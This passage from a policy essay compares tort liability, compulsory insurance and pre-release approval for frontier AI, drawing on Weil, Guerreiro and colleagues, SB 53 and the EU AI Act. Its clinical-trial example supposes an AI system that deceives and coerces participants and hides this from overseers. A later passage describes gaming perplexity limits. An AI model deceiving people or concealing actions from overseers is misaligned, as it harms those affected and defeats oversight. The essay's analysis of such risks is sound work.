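Weil thinks a change in the law on damages could make liability work even for catastrophes, and that liability suits AI better than a tax does. Carbon dioxide is easy to tax, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Victims of AI harm can often trace an injury to a specific system and the firm behind it, whereas the risk from AI is hard to tax. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore call a tax on AI risk impractical and give liability the role that a carbon price plays in climate policy. The contrast with climate change is more convincing when an AI agent does harm while working for a known company than when someone uses AI to commit fraud anonymously.

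A court could not collect damages for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes collecting them earlier, when a model does limited harm but could easily have done much more. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of the 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that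 risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

A $2 billion award charges the developer for the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, each developer expects before release to pay $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion in expected harm it creates. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion in each successful case, or $200 million per participant.

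Weil's formula can produce that larger award. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets the punitive damages for one plaintiff at

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *C_P* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction increases the award for plaintiffs whose injuries are closely tied to the catastrophic risk, meaning that preventing the injury would also have reduced that risk. The fraction equals 1 if all the injuries are equally tied to that risk.

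If there was a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm, *C_T* is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, which is the right amount. But Weil later describes estimating *C_T* by working out how much harm the system has actually done. *C_T* is then $10 million, and each award falls back to $20 million, as in the clinical trial example. The first reading, based on expected harm, fits the theory better. Weil's full paper also cites work by Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell on raising damages to offset the chance that an injurer escapes liability. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil endorsed the idea for harms that few victims sue over.

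How *C_T* is read also affects what developers try to prevent. Suppose a developer halves the chance of a near miss without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. If *C_T* is the harm expected in advance, the award doubles and the developer's expected payment stays the same. If *C_T* is the harm actually done, the expected payment halves, so the developer profits from removing the warning signs. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and wants the formula to put heavy weight on how closely each injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. But if a developer eliminated near misses completely, no lawsuit would arise to which the formula could apply.

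Larger awards also bring back the problem of firms that cannot pay. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. In the clinical trial example, the award would have to exceed that amount once the chance of a near miss fell below one in five.

American law is another obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to make them a high multiple of the victim's loss. In the example, the unscaled award is already 200 times the loss. Weil does not expect judges to change this themselves but thinks legislatures could, within constitutional limits.

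### Objections and replies

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to fill the gap until Congress or the states regulate frontier AI, and to support regulation after that. Besides the problems of proof and payment, they warn that tort law develops slowly, since cases can take years and most settle before a judgment. Weil replies that a legislature can set the rules in advance, and that developers will respond to the damages they expect, even before a court has awarded any.

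They also worry that the developers most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger. An optimistic developer will expect to owe less in damages than it would, and so take too little care. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, so that the developer must persuade a more cautious insurer that its model is safe.

A third dispute is over whether judges and juries can assess the technical questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt it, especially when many of the experts have ties to the developers. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system. But a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to justify a cheap precaution. To require a test that costs $1 million, it only needs to know that the test prevents more than $1 million of expected harm. A jury has to choose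 a number, and putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% instead of 0.02% raises the total award from $200 million to $2 billion. Weil argues that such errors matter little if they average out, but they don't average out if awards that are too high bankrupt the developer, because it then pays only part of them.

Weil's argument is stronger for new safety methods. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so a regulator can require only the methods that exist. Strict liability rewards developers for finding better ones, and van der Merwe and colleagues agree. The reward is still too small, because a developer that discovers a method pays less in damages but gains nothing when competitors copy it. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that safety research is a public good and suggests prizes and subsidies to pay for it.

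Weil concedes several other limits. Near misses may be too rare to give developers much reason to worry about punitive damages. Courts have no practical way to compensate people for election interference, or for the danger created when one developer publishes research that pushes its competitors to move faster. Foreign developers may have no assets within a court's reach unless countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. Governments are often immune from suit, so liability would do little if they took over the leading AI companies.

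### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement would make developers pay for risk before any harm occurs. In the version Weil describes on AXRP, a regulator decides how much harm a model could plausibly do and requires that much coverage. An insurer, rather than the regulator, judges how likely that harm is, and the developer can release the model only if an insurer will sell it a policy it can afford.

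If the developer with $5 billion in assets had to buy a $10 billion policy at a price that accurately reflected its precautions, its total cost would be $160 million with the basic safety programme, $125 million with the advanced one and $215 million with the comprehensive one. It would now choose the advanced programme. Only a much larger policy would make the comprehensive programme worthwhile, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap and may refuse to cover such uncertain risks at all.

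Insurance can also make firms less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can charge riskier firms more, inspect them, refuse coverage or make firms pay part of each loss. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged firms to meet formal requirements rather than reduce risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

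Trout describes several cases in which insurers can help, including judgment-proof firms, competitive races and overconfident founders. Insurers can help with judgment-proof firms because a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do is already too careless before it buys insurance. They can help most when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the firm's customers, since customers can punish an unsafe product by leaving. Whether insurers succeed depends on the type of firm, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

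Trout sees considerable potential in insurance for frontier AI but does not expect the market to realise it unaided. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they provide no independent check. Trout thinks a broad mandate that covers routine risks would be worse.

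Insurance does not replace liability. As Weil and Arnold point out, a company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it, and even compulsory premiums would not reflect the risk if courts never made the company pay.

### The law at the end of 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers throughout the United States. State courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. If it does, developers would also be subject to product liability, which has somewhat stricter rules. Courts could also impose strict liability by classifying frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town, but they seldom add activities to that category.

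The first large group of cases concerns chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one such case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026. California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. Another law it passed that year lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, but neither law makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

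In 2025 the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, the European Union's main proposal on the subject, after seeing no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of many claims but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused their injury. A separate directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

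Several American proposals would go further. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue developers, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

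The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would impose strict liability when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. But the bill applies only after a disaster, when the developer may be unable to pay, and the institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages for near misses. The bill also covers only models above 10²⁶ FLOPs, and some leading models already fall below that threshold.

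## Rules set in advance: required practices, testing and approval

A prescriptive rule can work even if no victim sues and the developer cannot pay damages, because the government can act on a breach before anyone is hurt. Pollution economists objected that such rules make clean-up cost more than necessary, but this objection is based only on the cost of the clean-up, and a tax or permit market also costs money to run.

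### When a rule is cheaper than a price

In *When Is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, Cole and Grossman (1999) add the cost of measurement and enforcement to the cost of cutting pollution. In the earlier example of firms A and B, trading reduced the cost of the cuts from $400 to $300. Suppose it costs $150 to meter both firms' emissions but only $20 to check that each has installed a filter. The rule then costs $420 in total, compared with $450 for the market.

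Their main evidence is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. That year the country had 86 monitors for sulphur dioxide in the air and one for ozone, and measurement at individual chimneys was even worse. Half the state agencies had fewer than ten budgeted posts. Inspectors could rarely tell how much a plant emitted, but they could see whether it had the required equipment and was running it. Continuous chimney monitors appeared in about 1975 and became affordable by 1990, in time for the sulphur dioxide market.

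The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the Act's benefits at more than $1.2 trillion in 1990 and its costs at about $26 billion. This shows that the rules were far better than no rules, but not that they were cheaper than a tax would have been. Cole and Grossman base the claim that they were cheaper on the poor state of monitoring and the lack of any study showing that a market would have done better after paying for its own monitoring and the switch. They conclude that rules do at least as well as prices where harm is cheap to reduce and expensive to measure.

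The harm from frontier AI is hard to measure, as the harm from air pollution was in America in 1970. An inspector cannot measure a model's risk but can check whether the developer tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, or protected its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The comparison is weaker for remedies, because no AI safeguard has an effect as well established as that of a scrubber, which removes a known share of the sulphur. Weil therefore wants liability to reward the search for better safeguards.

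The law professor Robert Cooter offered a more general test in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), according to a 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation*. A price is money charged for something the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. Doing slightly more of an activity costs slightly more under a price, but under a sanction the cost jumps at the legal limit, so most people stay within the limit and moderate changes in the penalty hardly affect them. Officials must therefore measure the harm correctly to set a price, and put the limit in the right place to set a sanction. Cooter advises them to choose whichever instrument needs the information that is cheaper to get.

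By this test, a rule suits security, since officials can learn what competent protection against theft looks like much more easily than they can estimate the damage a stolen model would do. The test is less helpful for deciding how capable a model may safely become, because officials know neither the harm nor where to set the limit.

### Testing followed by approval

Officials who do not know which AI systems to allow may be able to find out by requiring a trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares required trials with taxes in an economic model with one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer chooses how many households can use its AI system. The more households use it, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone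 or withdraws it, and withdrawal ends the harm.

The system harms people who do not use it, and the developer bears little or none of that harm. The developer also expects less harm than society does, and neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a tax. Suppose a full release would earn $50 million. Society sees a 50% chance that it will do $200 million of harm and a 50% chance that it will do none, so it expects $100 million of harm. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects only $20 million of harm.

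If the government charges the developer for the harm afterwards, the developer expects a profit of $30 million and releases the system at once, while society expects to lose $50 million. The charge would work if both sides had the same beliefs, but a developer that was certain its system was harmless would ignore it.

A charge of $100 million in advance does stop the release, and the government can set it without knowing what the developer believes. (If the developer would suffer some of the harm itself, the ideal tax also has to correct for its optimism about that harm.) Trials pose a greater difficulty. Suppose a trial would show for certain whether the system is harmful. If the system proved harmless, the tax would fall to zero and the developer would earn $50 million. Society thinks this is 50% likely, so it values the trial at $25 million. The developer thinks it is 90% likely, so it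 values the trial at $45 million.

Suppose that, by society's estimate, the trial's expected harm would exceed its earnings by $30 million. The developer would pay that $30 million through the tax and still run the trial, although society would expect to lose $5 million overall. To prevent this, the government would have to raise the tax by $20 million, the difference between the developer's valuation and society's. That difference depends on the developer's private beliefs, and asking about them would not help because a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

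In the paper, the developer chooses the size of the trial. A trial with *n* users gives an answer with probability (*n*/*k*)^α, where *k* is the number of users that guarantees one and α is between 0 and 1. The best size, up to a maximum of *k*, is

n = k(αΛN/k)^(1/(1−α))

*N* is the number of households. Λ is the expected later gain per household from having the answer, divided by the expected net loss now from each trial user, each weighted by the importance of its period. With 100 million households, a *k* of one million, an α of ½ and a Λ of 0.002, the best trial has 10,000 users. A developer whose optimism doubled its estimate of Λ would choose 40,000 users.

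Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the trial at the size that is best for society, then approve or refuse the full release based on the results. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large, so they all choose the cap, and the regulator does not need to know what any of them believes. The rule also works when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might do.

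### How far the result reaches

Even a simple tax per user can produce the right decision in the second period, if the regulator sets it at zero for a system worth releasing and at the full sale price for one that is not. The tax gets only the size of the trial wrong, and Guerreiro and colleagues do not estimate the resulting loss.

They also show that a discontinuous tax can have the same effect as the rule if it takes the developer's revenue unless the developer runs a trial of exactly the right size. In Cooter's terms, that tax is a sanction. The paper therefore shows that a penalty that jumps at the right threshold works better than a constant rate. Its reason differs from Weitzman's, which was uncertainty about the cost of cuts. To find the threshold, the regulator has to know *k*, α and Λ, and no agency has good estimates of these for a frontier model.

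The result also depends on using society's beliefs as the standard. If the developer in the example is right, an immediate release would be worth $30 million on average, and the rule delays or prevents it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging afterwards works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only slightly and can be made to pay.

A trial with ordinary users mostly reveals common harms. If one user in ten million would try to build a weapon with the system, a trial with 10,000 users has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a person. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system do harm, is better suited to such dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, counted red-teaming as a form of trial, but the 2026 version analyses only limited releases. Trials also lose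 their value if the developer publishes the model's weights, because published weights cannot be withdrawn. The regulator then has to decide at the start whether to allow the release.

### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) mainly require developers of frontier models to have a process for managing risk, and neither makes them wait for approval.

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk.

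These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment delayed some of the Act's other requirements and simplified smaller organisations' obligations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

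Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's bans and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, as close to their ideal policy. But companies enter the sandboxes voluntarily. The Commission can remove a dangerous general-purpose model from the market, but the Act does not require the limited trial that would reveal the danger before release.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

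Each developer thus writes its own standard, which the law makes binding. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer in that group. A developer that could save $20 million by skipping a test it had promised would still be at least $19 million better off after one such fine, unless the damage to its reputation cost it more than that.

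### Proposals from late 2026

Newer American proposals would give the government more power to stop a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

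| Proposal | Main requirement | When it could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | When the regulator finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval of advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | When the regulator finds a model dangerous, or when growth exceeds a limit |
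| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | During training, or for perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
| OpenAI's limits | Proof of adequate safeguards | Before exceeding each agreed level of capability |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval stage in Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model even though developers had no binding standards to show them in advance what to avoid, so it would give them less guidance than an ordinary sanction does.

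Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. Someone could steal a model while the developer is still testing it, and a model can speed up the development of its successor without going on sale. Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act address this by putting evaluators inside the companies.

Pachocki has suggested using perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale, to measure capability for OpenAI's limits. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower. A limit would forbid scores below some number until the developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

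Kaplan objects that perplexity is easy to game. A developer that wanted a worse score could make its model spread its probabilities more evenly, so that each correct word got 0.4 instead of 0.5. Perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5, even if the model still ranked the words in the same order and was just as useful. Inspectors with access to the model could look for this, but perplexity would still not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Perplexity could help regulators choose which models to examine more closely, but it is a poor basis for a fixed legal limit.

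### Outdated rules, uninformed regulators and capture

Rules can go out of date quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs already misses some leading models. California's legislature would have to amend the law to change that number, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself and designate models below it. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth of the compute to train an equally capable model.

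Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. Evaluators inside a company would reduce this gap, but they would depend on its staff for explanations and might hope to work there later. Approval agencies also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for harmful products they approve but seldom notices useful ones they delay.

Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In 1977, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States persuaded Congress to effectively require scrubbers at new power plants, whatever coal the plants burned. Cole and Grossman report that many utilities then switched from cleaner western coal to cheaper, dirtier coal, and that total sulphur emissions may have risen as a result.

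David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Compliance costs can protect large firms. A $20 million safety programme would take 20% of annual revenue at a firm that earns $100 million, but only 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion. Exempting smaller firms, as SB 53 does for its main duties, removes much of this advantage. Amodei's proposed wait would also affect the leading company first.

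*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a different way to keep rules current. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

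Hadfield and Clark's proposal would keep political choices with the government and let specialists work out the technical details. But the private regulators would depend on fees from the companies they oversee. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest when they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent a similar failure.

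This kind of supervision works best for frequent harms, such as fraud or crashes of self-driving cars, because the government can compare the private regulators' records. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If one regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another's had a 0.1% chance, the first would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, against 99.5% for the second. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.
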